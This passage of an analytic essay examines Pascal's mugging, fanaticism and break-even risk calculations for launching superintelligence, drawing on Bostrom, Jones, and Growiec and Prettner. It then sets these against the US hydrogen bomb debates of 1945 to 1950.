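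The rule must be narrow to work. Jonas applied it to nuclear reactors as well as nuclear weapons, and he also forbade any risk to "the essence of man", a ban that could cover almost any new technology. Nordhaus worried that people who considered existential risks infinitely bad might fight preventive wars over barely foreseeable shifts in power. Rendall accepts that the rule, applied broadly, would produce paralysis and paranoia, so he limits it to a few truly apocalyptic dangers, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war. He concedes that the list may grow as technology develops, but suggests that extreme care would then be the only reasonable response.

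That is persuasive when holding back is safe, as it is for the patient with acne. It isn't safe for Bostrom's heart patient, or for humanity if abandoning a technology exposes us to some other well-grounded apocalyptic danger. Jonas's rule then forbids both building and not building, and we have to go back to comparing probabilities. The rule also relies on his claim that the possible gains are finite and much smaller than the losses, which a supporter of the forgone-benefit wager denies. So the rule applies only where there is a known way for a technology to cause an irreversible catastrophe and waiting carries no comparable danger.

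### Pascal's mugging

Even if the stake is finite, enormous stakes with tiny probabilities remain a problem. Yudkowsky introduced a story called "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 to illustrate it, and Bostrom published a version in 2009 that Hájek and Jackson retell. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in 10 quadrillion.

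Expected value of handing over the wallet = 1,000 quadrillion × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days

An expected gain of a hundred days is more than one day, so Pascal hands over his wallet. If he had been a thousand times more sceptical, the expected gain would have been a tenth of a day and he would have kept it. But the mugger could then just as easily promise a thousand times as many days. Pascal might reasonably reply that larger promises are less believable. That protects him only if his confidence always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it isn't obvious why it would.

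Hájek and Jackson point out that any stranger in the street has some tiny chance of giving him the same reward, so he ought to offer people his wallet even without a mugger. Some philosophers answer that for each mugger there could be another who would give the same reward for refusing, and that the two possibilities cancel. This answer has the same problem that Rendall found with the aliens. With 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, the slightest difference between the two probabilities would decide the matter.

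There is also a statistical reason to distrust such arguments. Suppose that many speculative projects each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, and that half of our estimates are a thousand times too high and half are a thousand times too low. The average estimate is then about 500 times the truth, because the overestimates are off by far more in absolute terms. If we choose the project that looks best, we will certainly choose one whose chances we have overestimated. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this point, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse, and adds that the problem gets worse as the estimates become more uncertain.

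### Should we ignore very small probabilities?

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that Pascal was right to give up his wallet. Hájek and Jackson define it as the claim that, for any guaranteed finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good that would be better to have at that probability. In their example, a donor could save a thousand people from malaria for certain. A fanatic would prefer a one-in-10,000 chance of a large enough benefit, such as saving a billion people from an unlikely catastrophe.

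This view is surprisingly hard to reject. Someone who is certain to save a thousand people could trade that for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten thousand, which seems a good trade. Each further trade makes success another one per cent less likely and multiplies the number of people by ten. Each looks as good as the last, but after 1,375 trades in all, the chance of saving anybody has fallen below one in a million. If every trade is an improvement, that final gamble must be better than the certainty of saving a thousand people.

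We could refuse one of the trades, but then we'd be turning down a vast increase in the number of people saved to avoid a one per cent reduction in the chance of saving them. If no larger number would change our minds, that is extraordinarily cautious. Or we could deny that preferences carry over from one step to the next, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas, in the paper Hájek and Jackson cite, argue that these are the only alternatives to fanaticism. A ceiling on value amounts to the first alternative, extreme caution, because near the ceiling no further gain is worth a noticeable risk.

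Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, claiming only that its consequences are easier to accept than those of rejecting it. Monton rejects it, arguing in 2019 that we don't have to maximise expected utility and can ignore sufficiently far-fetched possibilities. The philosopher Nicholas Smith puts a similar idea more formally, arguing that every gamble has some probability below which a rational person need not consider the outcomes.

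Most people ignore tiny probabilities, which gets rid of the mugger at once, but nobody has found a good place for the threshold. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million, and it still makes sense to wear a seatbelt. Two such journeys a day for seventy years add up to about 50,000, with a total chance of a serious crash of about one in 2,000. Someone who rounded each journey's risk down to zero would never wear a seatbelt, and so would ignore a lifetime risk that nobody thinks negligible. Whether a probability falls below the threshold can therefore depend on whether we consider one journey or a lifetime of them. Kosonen, another philosopher, argues that people who discount small probabilities can be led through a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

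Small probabilities also differ in how much we know about them. Hájek and Jackson discuss a warlord who has a medicine that could save millions of lives. She will release it if you give her your wallet and it then snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance is tiny, but paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger, perhaps because we have weather records for Los Angeles and none for magic. This suggests that Monton has a better case for dismissing far-fetched possibilities than he would have for dismissing every probability below a certain size. But people disagree about what is far-fetched, and advocates of a technology will rarely agree that their own forecasts are.

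Hájek and Jackson leave the dispute open, and every theory either side has offered so far has some very unattractive consequence. Most decisions about technology don't depend on settling it. Someone choosing between two options with probabilities of 5 and 10 per cent can do the arithmetic without solving Pascal's mugging. The practical task is to check whether an argument relies on infinite stakes or tiny probabilities, where decision theory has no accepted answer.

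### Dividing the probability by a thousand

A simple way to test whether an argument depends on its key probability is to divide that probability by a thousand, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the conclusion effectively depends only on the size of the stake.

The fire insurance is an ordinary bet by this standard. Dividing both advisers' probabilities by a thousand reduces the expected gain from $230 to 23 cents, which is too little to justify paying $200. The infinite version of the forgone-benefit wager reaches the same conclusion no matter what number its probabilities are divided by. The conclusion of a more modest argument for building might depend on the probabilities. For example, a person with 40 years left to live might be offered a technology with an even chance of giving her a thousand years or killing her immediately. The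 gamble is worth 500 years on average, which is better than 40. If the chance of success were a thousand times lower, it would be worth six months, and she should refuse. That argument may have other flaws, but it isn't Pascalian, because lowering the probability changes its conclusion.

Pascal's mugger seems to pass this test as an ordinary gambler, because his first offer stops being attractive when we divide the probability by a thousand. But unlike an ordinary gambler, he can restore the conclusion by naming a bigger number. So we also have to ask where the size of the stake came from, and whether an advocate could multiply it by a thousand without new evidence.

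The test can also err in the other direction, by raising a false alarm about a cheap precaution. Paying a dollar to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing a million dollars is worthwhile, and would be even if the chance were one in 10,000. Nobody would call that Pascalian, because the original probability was high. An argument that survives the test is suspect when the real probability is tiny, or when nobody has much idea what it is.

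### Is AI risk a Pascal's wager?

Critics of AI safety sometimes say that the whole subject depends on the Pascalian argument that disaster is wildly improbable but so bad that we must prepare for it anyway. Speyer calls this a strawman and says that no major advocate of AI safety has argued that way. Leben's version of the precautionary wager comes fairly close to this argument, though he ultimately rejects its conclusion.

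The usual reply to the Pascal's-wager objection is that the probabilities people claim are not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99 per cent. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but still mattered because the future was so big. The paper's own guess is much lower, at perhaps 1 per cent, but that is still an ordinary probability, about the same as the chance that a random person has red hair.

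These answers show that the argument, as its advocates make it, has the same form as an argument for insurance. They don't show that the risk is high, because they come from people who chose to work on the problem and who, the author admits, may influence one another. Someone who thinks 10 per cent is far too high should say so and explain why, rather than call the argument Pascalian.

For people alive now, the case for a pause can depend on how small the risk of everyone dying is. With eight billion people alive, a six-month pause that cut this risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would save 80 million lives on average, while the delay could cause up to 31 million deaths. If both probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the pause would save only 80,000 lives on average and would no longer be worthwhile.

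The calculation changes if we count all the future lives in "Astronomical Waste", where even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs years of delay. The pause would then still be worthwhile if we divided the probabilities by a thousand, or even a million. Both calculations use the same claimed risk of 10 per cent, so someone can hold an ordinary view about the danger of AI and a Pascalian view about how much we should sacrifice to reduce it.

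The astronomical version also depends on humanity having a good chance of reaching that enormous future. The paper *High risk, low reward* argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is much less valuable when the risk is high. For example, if the chance of extinction stayed at one in five every century, people who got through this century could expect to last only about four more, rather than the billion years assumed in the astronomical estimates. A pessimist can reply that the danger is temporary and that we will be much safer once it has passed, which may be true, but that claim also needs evidence.

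A reader who works in AI safety replied to the essay that the risk may be substantial even though a typical person has only a tiny chance of changing it. This is a reasonable worry for someone choosing a career, though it applies to voting as well. It applies much less to a government that could impose a pause. The government still has to ask how much its pause would reduce the risk, because a large risk of catastrophe doesn't justify a pause that would leave it almost unchanged.

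Speyer notes that very pessimistic people can end up on the other side of the argument. If humanity's chance of surviving AI were really one in a billion, struggling on because a good future would be so wonderful would itself be Pascalian. It would mean multiplying a tiny probability by the value of a utopia instead of the harm of a disaster.

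## Calculating how much risk the benefits would justify

If a technology's benefits are finite, we can calculate the highest risk worth taking to get them, called the break-even risk. If success would double what we have now, the gamble is worth taking on average as long as the chance of losing everything is below one half. If success would make things ten times better, the limit is nine in ten. For superintelligence, published estimates of the break-even risk range from just under 100% to one in 87,000 or lower. The result depends mainly on which benefits are counted and for whom, and on how quickly extra wealth is assumed to lose its value.

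### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people face a constant yearly chance of dying. Someone with a one-in-forty chance of dying each year will live another 40 years on average, so life expectancy is one divided by yearly mortality. Write *m* for yearly mortality and *q* for quality of life, with 0 marking life without superintelligence and 1 marking life after a successful launch. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, the expected years of life, adjusted for quality, are:

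Never launching = *q*₀ ÷ *m*₀

Launching now = (1 − *x*) × *q*₁ ÷ *m*₁

Launching is better when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. He considers this conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill young people. If quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

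He also considers a technology that adds only 20 years, perhaps because it cures some diseases but leaves ageing alone. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. The whole difference comes from the ratio between the life people could gain and the life they would be risking:

| Life expectancy after success | Break-even risk, same quality of life | Break-even risk, life twice as good |
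|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0% | 50% |
| 50 years | 20% | 60% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% |
| 400 years | 90% | 95% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

The first 40 extra years raise the break-even risk to 50 per cent, and the next 1,320 raise it by only another 47 points. It therefore matters little whether people would live for 1,400 years or 700, since 700 years would still give a break-even risk of 94 per cent. It matters much more whether a superintelligence that didn't kill us would cure ageing at all. Suppose it had a one-in-ten chance of doing so and otherwise left lifespans as they are. Average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77 per cent. If the chance were one in a hundred, the break-even risk would be about 25 per cent.

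The formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One reader of Bostrom's online posting objected that a near miss could leave many people in servitude they could not escape, for instance if a few powerful people controlled the AI. If failure meant living 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

### When extra years are worth less

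So far the calculation has treated a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Bostrom doubts that most people value extra years in proportion to their number. He thinks few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even if someone added $10,000 to the prize.

To allow for this, he raises the number of years to a power below one, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. Studies in health economics typically put the power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74 as his middle value. He applies it to his models of when to launch, but it works just as well for the choice between now and never:

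*x* < 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)^0.74 = 93 per cent

Over the full range of powers, the limit runs from 90 to 95 per cent. For the technology that adds only 20 years, the middle value lowers the limit from 33 to 26 per cent. These small changes make the result look robust.

But the middle value also implies that people would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double the years they have left. Some people with a terminal illness might, but it is hard to believe that many healthy people would. Readers can work out their own limit from the risk they would accept for one doubling. Going from 40 years to 1,400 is a little over five doublings, and on this kind of curve each doubling justifies giving up the same share of the remaining chance of survival.

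| Highest risk of death you would accept to double your remaining years | Highest risk you should then accept to have 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

Impatience makes a large difference too. Economists often discount the future, which means that they count a benefit for less the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's timing models, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now, so most of the 1,400 years are worth almost nothing today. In the launch-or-never formula, the discount rate is simply added to both mortality rates:

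*x* < 1 − (0.0007 + 0.03) ÷ (0.025 + 0.03) = 44 per cent

With both the discount rate and the middle power, the limit is about 35 per cent. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 44 per cent limit would rise to 72 per cent. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's claims about what superintelligence could do for medicine can therefore still arrive at a limit far below 97 per cent.

### Counting consumption instead of years

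Economists have tended to ask how much risk of extinction faster economic growth would justify. The usual starting point is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) by Charles Jones. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at five times what they consume in that year. For every later year, another year of AI then adds 10 per cent of a year's consumption, while the expected loss from extinction is 1 per cent of five years' consumption, or 5 per cent of a year's. The gain is larger, so the planner leaves the AI running. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared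 with staying alive. Once they value a year of life at ten times their consumption, the gain and the loss are equal, and the planner switches the AI off.

Jones found that the best running time was highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. He also found that the planner should tolerate much more total risk if AI lowers death rates as well as making people richer. In 2025 he studied how much people should spend on reducing the risk.

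Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)* (slang for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity), compare two futures. In the first, nobody builds AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people, and consumption grows at its historical rate of about 1.75 per cent a year. In the second, such AI takes over the important decisions, because human managers would be too slow for a fully automated economy. If its goals match ours, consumption grows by perhaps 30 per cent a year, the top of their 20 to 30 per cent estimate for historical growth in computing power. If its goals don't match ours, everyone dies at once.

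The break-even risk has the same form as Bostrom's:

Break-even risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare if AI goes well)

But welfare here comes from consumption, and it depends on a measure of risk aversion written as the Greek letter theta, θ. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When it is higher than 1, welfare approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the thresholds are:

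| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001%, or one in 87,000 |

The first row is Pascal's wager again. At a θ of 0.7, welfare grows faster than discounting can shrink it, so a successful future has infinite value and any chance of it justifies the gamble. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, because most estimates based on people's behaviour are above 1. They conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid developing this kind of AI in nearly every case unless it were almost completely safe. (One passage of their paper gives the threshold as 0.0028 per cent, but this is a slip for 0.28.)

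That threshold depends heavily on how close welfare already is to its ceiling. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. That is like spending $47,000 a year when one dollar a year is enough to live on. At a θ of 1.5, welfare has already reached 99.5 per cent of its ceiling, so no future could be more than about half a per cent better than the present, and ordinary growth would supply part of that improvement anyway.

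If people today consume fifty times subsistence instead, the same person would need $940 a year to survive, which is much closer to what the world's poorest people live on. The formula then gives a threshold of about 9 per cent when θ is 1.5, and about 1 per cent when it is 2. Both thresholds are still cautious, and well below some of the risk estimates that AI company leaders have given. But a technology with a 9 per cent chance of killing everyone is far from "almost completely safe", so Growiec and Prettner's headline result depends as much on the assumed subsistence level as on risk aversion.

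Discounting produces another odd result. With a θ of 1.5, the planner rejects any risk of immediate extinction above 0.28 per cent, but accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. The two limits are equivalent because, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, everything after 196 years contributes about 0.28 per cent of total value. People who find the first limit reassuringly cautious may still object to the second.

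### A risk worth taking may still be worth reducing

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk. They set θ to 1, the more permissive case. Faced with a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to be certain that AI would go well.

That sacrifice would be more bearable than it sounds because the economy would be growing by 30 per cent a year, so the remaining eighth of consumption would grow to today's level in about seven years. Even a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1 per cent chance of extinction fifty years later, would justify giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption a year. Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic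 risks from AI.

The same planner would launch at any risk below 45 per cent if nothing could be done to reduce the risk. A 10 per cent risk is well below this break-even point, but removing it would still be worth an enormous sacrifice. If the risk is below break-even, launching is better than never launching, but it doesn't follow that we should launch without trying to make the technology safer.

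### Why the answers are so far apart

The gap between 97 per cent and 0.28 per cent comes partly from the assumed length of life, not just from how cautious each calculation is. Suppose Growiec and Prettner's cautious planner counts only people alive now and assumes the benefit Bostrom has in mind, lives of 1,400 years. At the same 3 per cent discount rate and with no change in θ, the threshold rises from 0.28 to about 44 per cent. This happens because the ceiling limits only how good any one year can be, so a thousand good years are still worth far more than forty.

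The models also differ in what happens if nobody launches. In Bostrom's model, everyone whose welfare counts will die, after 40 years on average. Growiec and Prettner's model counts the welfare of humanity as a whole, which continues because new people replace those who die. Never launching therefore means forgoing some extra wealth in their model, but almost all of the life people might have had in Bostrom's. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the gamble would look better if AI reduced mortality, but add that AI might also increase the risk of other catastrophes, for example by helping someone design a deadly pathogen.

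| Calculation | Benefit counted | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| The same, with each extra year worth less | 1,400 years instead of 40 | 93% |
| The same as the first, with a 3% discount rate | 1,400 years instead of 40 | 44% |
| Bostrom, with ageing uncured | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1 | Consumption growth of 30% a year | 45% |
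| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | Consumption growth of 30% a year | 0.28% |
| The same, with a higher subsistence level | Consumption growth of 30% a year | 9% |

Growiec and Prettner themselves point out a further weakness in the economists' measure of risk aversion. The measure comes from studies of individual behavior, including how people spread their spending over time. Nobody knows whether it also describes how much risk of extinction humanity should accept, and Growiec and Prettner ask readers to treat their results with caution.

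### Counting people who don't exist yet

Moving from a person-affecting view to an impersonal one can lower or raise the break-even risk. Suppose a successful launch would lead to the 10³⁰ future lives in the astronomical estimate, and that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the same future without superintelligence. Launching is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 50 per cent. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of getting there by other means, the limit is 10 per cent. But if superintelligence is the only way to reach that future, the limit is close to 100 per cent, which is even higher than Bostrom's. The impersonal view favours caution mainly because it implies that little is lost by waiting, and that reason doesn't apply when the only choices are to launch now or never.

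The eight billion people alive today hardly affect that calculation. One reader of Bostrom's post, who favours faster AI development, called this ghastly and refused to take seriously any moral theory that treats living people as a rounding error. Other readers were just as appalled by a calculation in which human extinction matters only because it shortens the lives of people alive at the time.

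Most people probably fall somewhere between the two, and the formula can accommodate them. Suppose living people value humanity's survival after their own deaths as much as another 40 years of their own lives, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. The break-even risk for a 1,400-year life then falls only slightly, from 97 to 94 per cent, but the break-even risk for a 60-year life falls from 33 to 20 per cent. If they value humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own lives, the break-even risk for a 1,400-year life drops to 49 per cent. This lends some support to Haggstrom's objection that Bostrom leaves out what people want for future generations. How much the omission matters depends on how strongly they want it, which Bostrom's critics haven't tried to estimate.

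### A certain death for some or a chance of death for all

Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can also stand for the share of the population that dies. A reader of the online posting pointed out that the formula would then approve of a technology that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years of life, a deal the reader expected almost everyone to find abhorrent. But a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

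Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains are distributed and the declining value of extra years, and he doesn't think even his more elaborate models support a particular policy. He added that killing part of the population would make the lives of survivors and victims very unequal, and that there may be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technological progress to continue.

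The first part of the reply is right, and anyone who quotes the 97 per cent as a risk Bostrom would accept is misquoting him. But Bostrom writes in his abstract that the fuller models suggest "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The reader's comparison still applies to those lower probabilities. Haggstrom complains that because the paper considers only existing people, Bostrom can disown its conclusions when someone objects, while policymakers may take them literally.

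The distinction between killing and letting die is also awkward for Bostrom, because it can count against launching. If a superintelligence wiped out humanity, its developers would have killed people, whereas people who declined to build it would only have failed to save others from ageing. Two other readers argued about this distinction. One said that slowing research doesn't harm patients the way a factory harms people by emitting carcinogens. The other answered that holding a gun to a surgeon's head does harm the patient, and that a government that forces AI companies to stop is doing something similar.

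The break-even formula gives a year of life lost because of the launch the same weight as a year lost because nobody launched. If we treat the first as ten times as bad, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97 to 77 per cent for a 1,400-year life, and from 33 to about 5 per cent for a 60-year life. This moral judgement can therefore decide whether to launch when the benefits are modest, but it makes little difference when they are spectacular.

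People may also have good reason to fear a shared risk more than separate ones. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because when individuals die, others survive and have children. They cite evolutionary arguments that the most successful strategies are more averse to dangers that strike everybody at once.

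### The old and the young

Average life expectancy can rise while many people's own life expectancy falls. Imagine a world of two people, one with 10 years left to live and one with 60. A technology would give each of them another 20 years but has a 30 per cent chance of killing both.

| | Expected years without it | Expected years with it |
|---|---|---|
| Older person | 10 | 0.7 × 30 = 21 |
| Younger person | 60 | 0.7 × 80 = 56 |
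| Total | 70 | 77 |

The older person gains 11 years on average and the younger one loses four, so the total goes up and a planner who adds up years would launch. Considering only their own interests, the older person should accept a risk of up to 67 per cent and the younger one only 25 per cent. If the technology gave both of them 1,400 years, their limits would be 99 and 96 per cent, so a large enough gain removes much of the conflict between them.

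Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict over when to launch. He expects people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy to do better from an early launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. Many moral theories give extra weight to people who are badly off, and he argues that this favours launching earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

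It is less obvious that the old are worse off, because although they have fewer years left, they have already lived more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just from having lived for less time.

Bostrom rejects another view, which he calls the "full cup", on which dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, an early launch would mostly endanger the young, who haven't had their seventy years. He thinks the view seems attractive because old age currently brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure.

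As evidence, he cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their remaining time they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of twelve. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance.

This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it also counts against the claim that people in poor health have little to lose. Those patients rated a year of their present lives as worth at least eleven-twelfths of a year in excellent health. By Bostrom's formula, restoring their health without extending their lives would justify a risk of at most one in twelve.

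### Asking the people at risk

Haggstrom guesses, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects they would think you were crazy for asking.

If he is right, the declining value of extra years would not easily explain their refusal. On the curve used earlier, someone with 40 years left who turned down a 1 per cent risk for another 960 years would also turn down a risk of about one in 450 to double the years they had left. People who refuse may doubt that the technology would work, be thinking of their grandchildren, or not want to live in such a changed world. Bostrom lists several such reasons why people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow self-interest. A useful survey would therefore have to state the benefit, the risk and what would happen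 otherwise, and then ask people to explain their answers.

One response is that people are confused about what they want and that experts should choose for them. Haggstrom doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he objects to risking everyone's life to give people something they never asked for. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority instead. A majority vote would still expose the minority to the risk. Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, who can refuse the operation, people can't opt out of a superintelligence that someone else has launched.

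In practice there may be no vote, and Growiec and Prettner expect a small number of political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision. They suspect that these people are unusually willing to gamble, or feel forced to by their competitors. They suggest representing this with a θ of 1 or less. With the growth and discount rates used above, this raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 0.28 per cent to 45 per cent or more.

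## Checking the argument against decisions on nuclear weapons

In January 1950, after three months of largely secret debate, President Harry Truman decided that the United States would try to build a hydrogen bomb. Advocates had argued that somebody was bound to build it, while opponents had argued that a weapon of unlimited power was too dangerous to exist. In 1957 three physicists told his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, that more nuclear testing would produce a "clean" bomb with hardly any radioactive fallout, so banning tests seemed to mean giving up a major benefit. The first case mainly tests the claim that a possible technology is inevitable, and the second tests the claim that a pause would forfeit great benefits.

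### "If the development is possible"

The atomic bombs of 1945 got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the "Super", would use a fission bomb to start fusion, the joining of light atoms, in deuterium. Deuterium is a cheap form of hydrogen, and designers could make the explosion as big as they liked by adding more of it.

In September 1945 four physicists who advised the government, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes Compton explaining that they "should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the disaster that using it would cause. He in effect proposed a pause, suggesting that the question be looked at again in ten years, when an international government might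 exist that could make the work safe or unnecessary.

Edward Teller, who had spent most of the last year of the war on the Super, thought this was a mistake. He wrote to Fermi on 31 October that the United States could build the bomb in five years and ought to. He argued that other countries could plan their research to get the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb at about the same time. "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it," he wrote, and Americans could only delay it by some years. He also expected international control to be more stable if everyone knew the full extent of the danger.

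Teller's conclusion doesn't follow just from the weapon being possible. Somebody also has to want it enough to pay for it, and has to solve the remaining technical problems. Teller had reason to think that other countries would try, but he also conceded that Americans could delay the bomb by some years, which was what Compton wanted. Their real disagreement was over whether politics would improve in the meantime, and physics couldn't settle that.

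Norris Bradbury, the new director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wanted to study the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb, because someone would someday have to know whether it was feasible. He compared the work to cancer research, in which people study a disease they have no wish to catch. He told colleagues in 1945 that a Super "couldn't happen in our time in any event", but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb seven years later.

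A conference at Los Alamos in 1946 concluded that a Super would probably work, and that simple changes would fix any faults in the design. Fermi was less sure, and in 1947 he told a meeting that the project needed a theorist as able as Teller but much more pessimistic. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find the idea behind the successful design until 1951. Teller had therefore been right that the weapon was possible, well before anybody knew how to build it.

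Galison and Bernstein show that most of the scientists changed their minds, some of them more than once. Fermi supported work on the Super in 1944, opposed it in 1945, supported it again in 1947 and opposed it again in 1949. Compton, who had preferred defeat in war to winning with the Super, was urging the government by 1947 or 1948 to get the weapon first. The cold war had changed his view of what would happen if the United States held back, and this influenced him more than any new estimate of what the bomb could do.

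### The advice to Truman

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that this would take four or five years, but nearly everyone in Washington was surprised. Teller, Lawrence and others called for a crash programme to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether it should begin one.

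The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, within five years. It expected the bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles, and saw no technical limit on the damage if a ship or submarine carried it. No member present supported a high-priority programme. The members also wanted the public to know that the Super had no known or foreseen non-military uses.

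Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, said that the United States should never produce the weapon. They thought that the danger to humanity wholly outweighed any military advantage, and warned that the weapon could become a "weapon of genocide". They answered the argument that the Russians might succeed anyway by saying that an American programme would not deter them, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super.

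In a separate opinion, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors. Their proposal was closer to a conditional moratorium than to the abandonment that the majority recommended.

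Neither group wanted to stop nuclear research. The committee recommended more fission weapons and strongly supported the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to burn more efficiently. The booster would teach physicists a good deal about fusion. But the committee saw no way to be sure that a given design of the Super would work except by building and testing it, so the United States could not know for certain before deciding whether to build one.

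The five commissioners also disagreed. In November they sent Truman a joint memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), with individual statements attached. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two colleagues opposed going ahead at that time. Lilienthal argued that the Super would add little to the damage the United States could already do, and that building a weapon with no peaceful use would persuade much of the world that Americans had given up on peace.

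Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean feared that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a monopoly and frighten America's allies. He also thought Soviet leaders might put off a war if they knew a single American bomb could destroy Moscow.

| | What was at stake | What would happen if the United States held back |
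|---|---|---|
| Teller, 1945 | American security and the prospects for international control | Other countries would build the bomb, perhaps some years later |
| Oppenheimer, Conant and four others, 1949 | The future of the human race | The Russians might build it, but atomic bombs would still be enough for retaliation |
| Fermi and Rabi, 1949 | The same, along with America's moral standing | Other countries might join a pledge, and instruments would probably detect a test |
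| Dean, 1949 | A Soviet monopoly, and a chance to deter war | The Russians could gain the monopoly, and allies might lose confidence |

The two sides used almost the same probability. All five commissioners accepted that the Super had a better than even chance of working, and that the Russians could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans. They disagreed about what a Soviet lead would mean. So the argument was not strictly Pascalian, even though both sides described enormous stakes. If the Super had had a one in two thousand chance of working, both Dean and the opponents would have had much less to fear.

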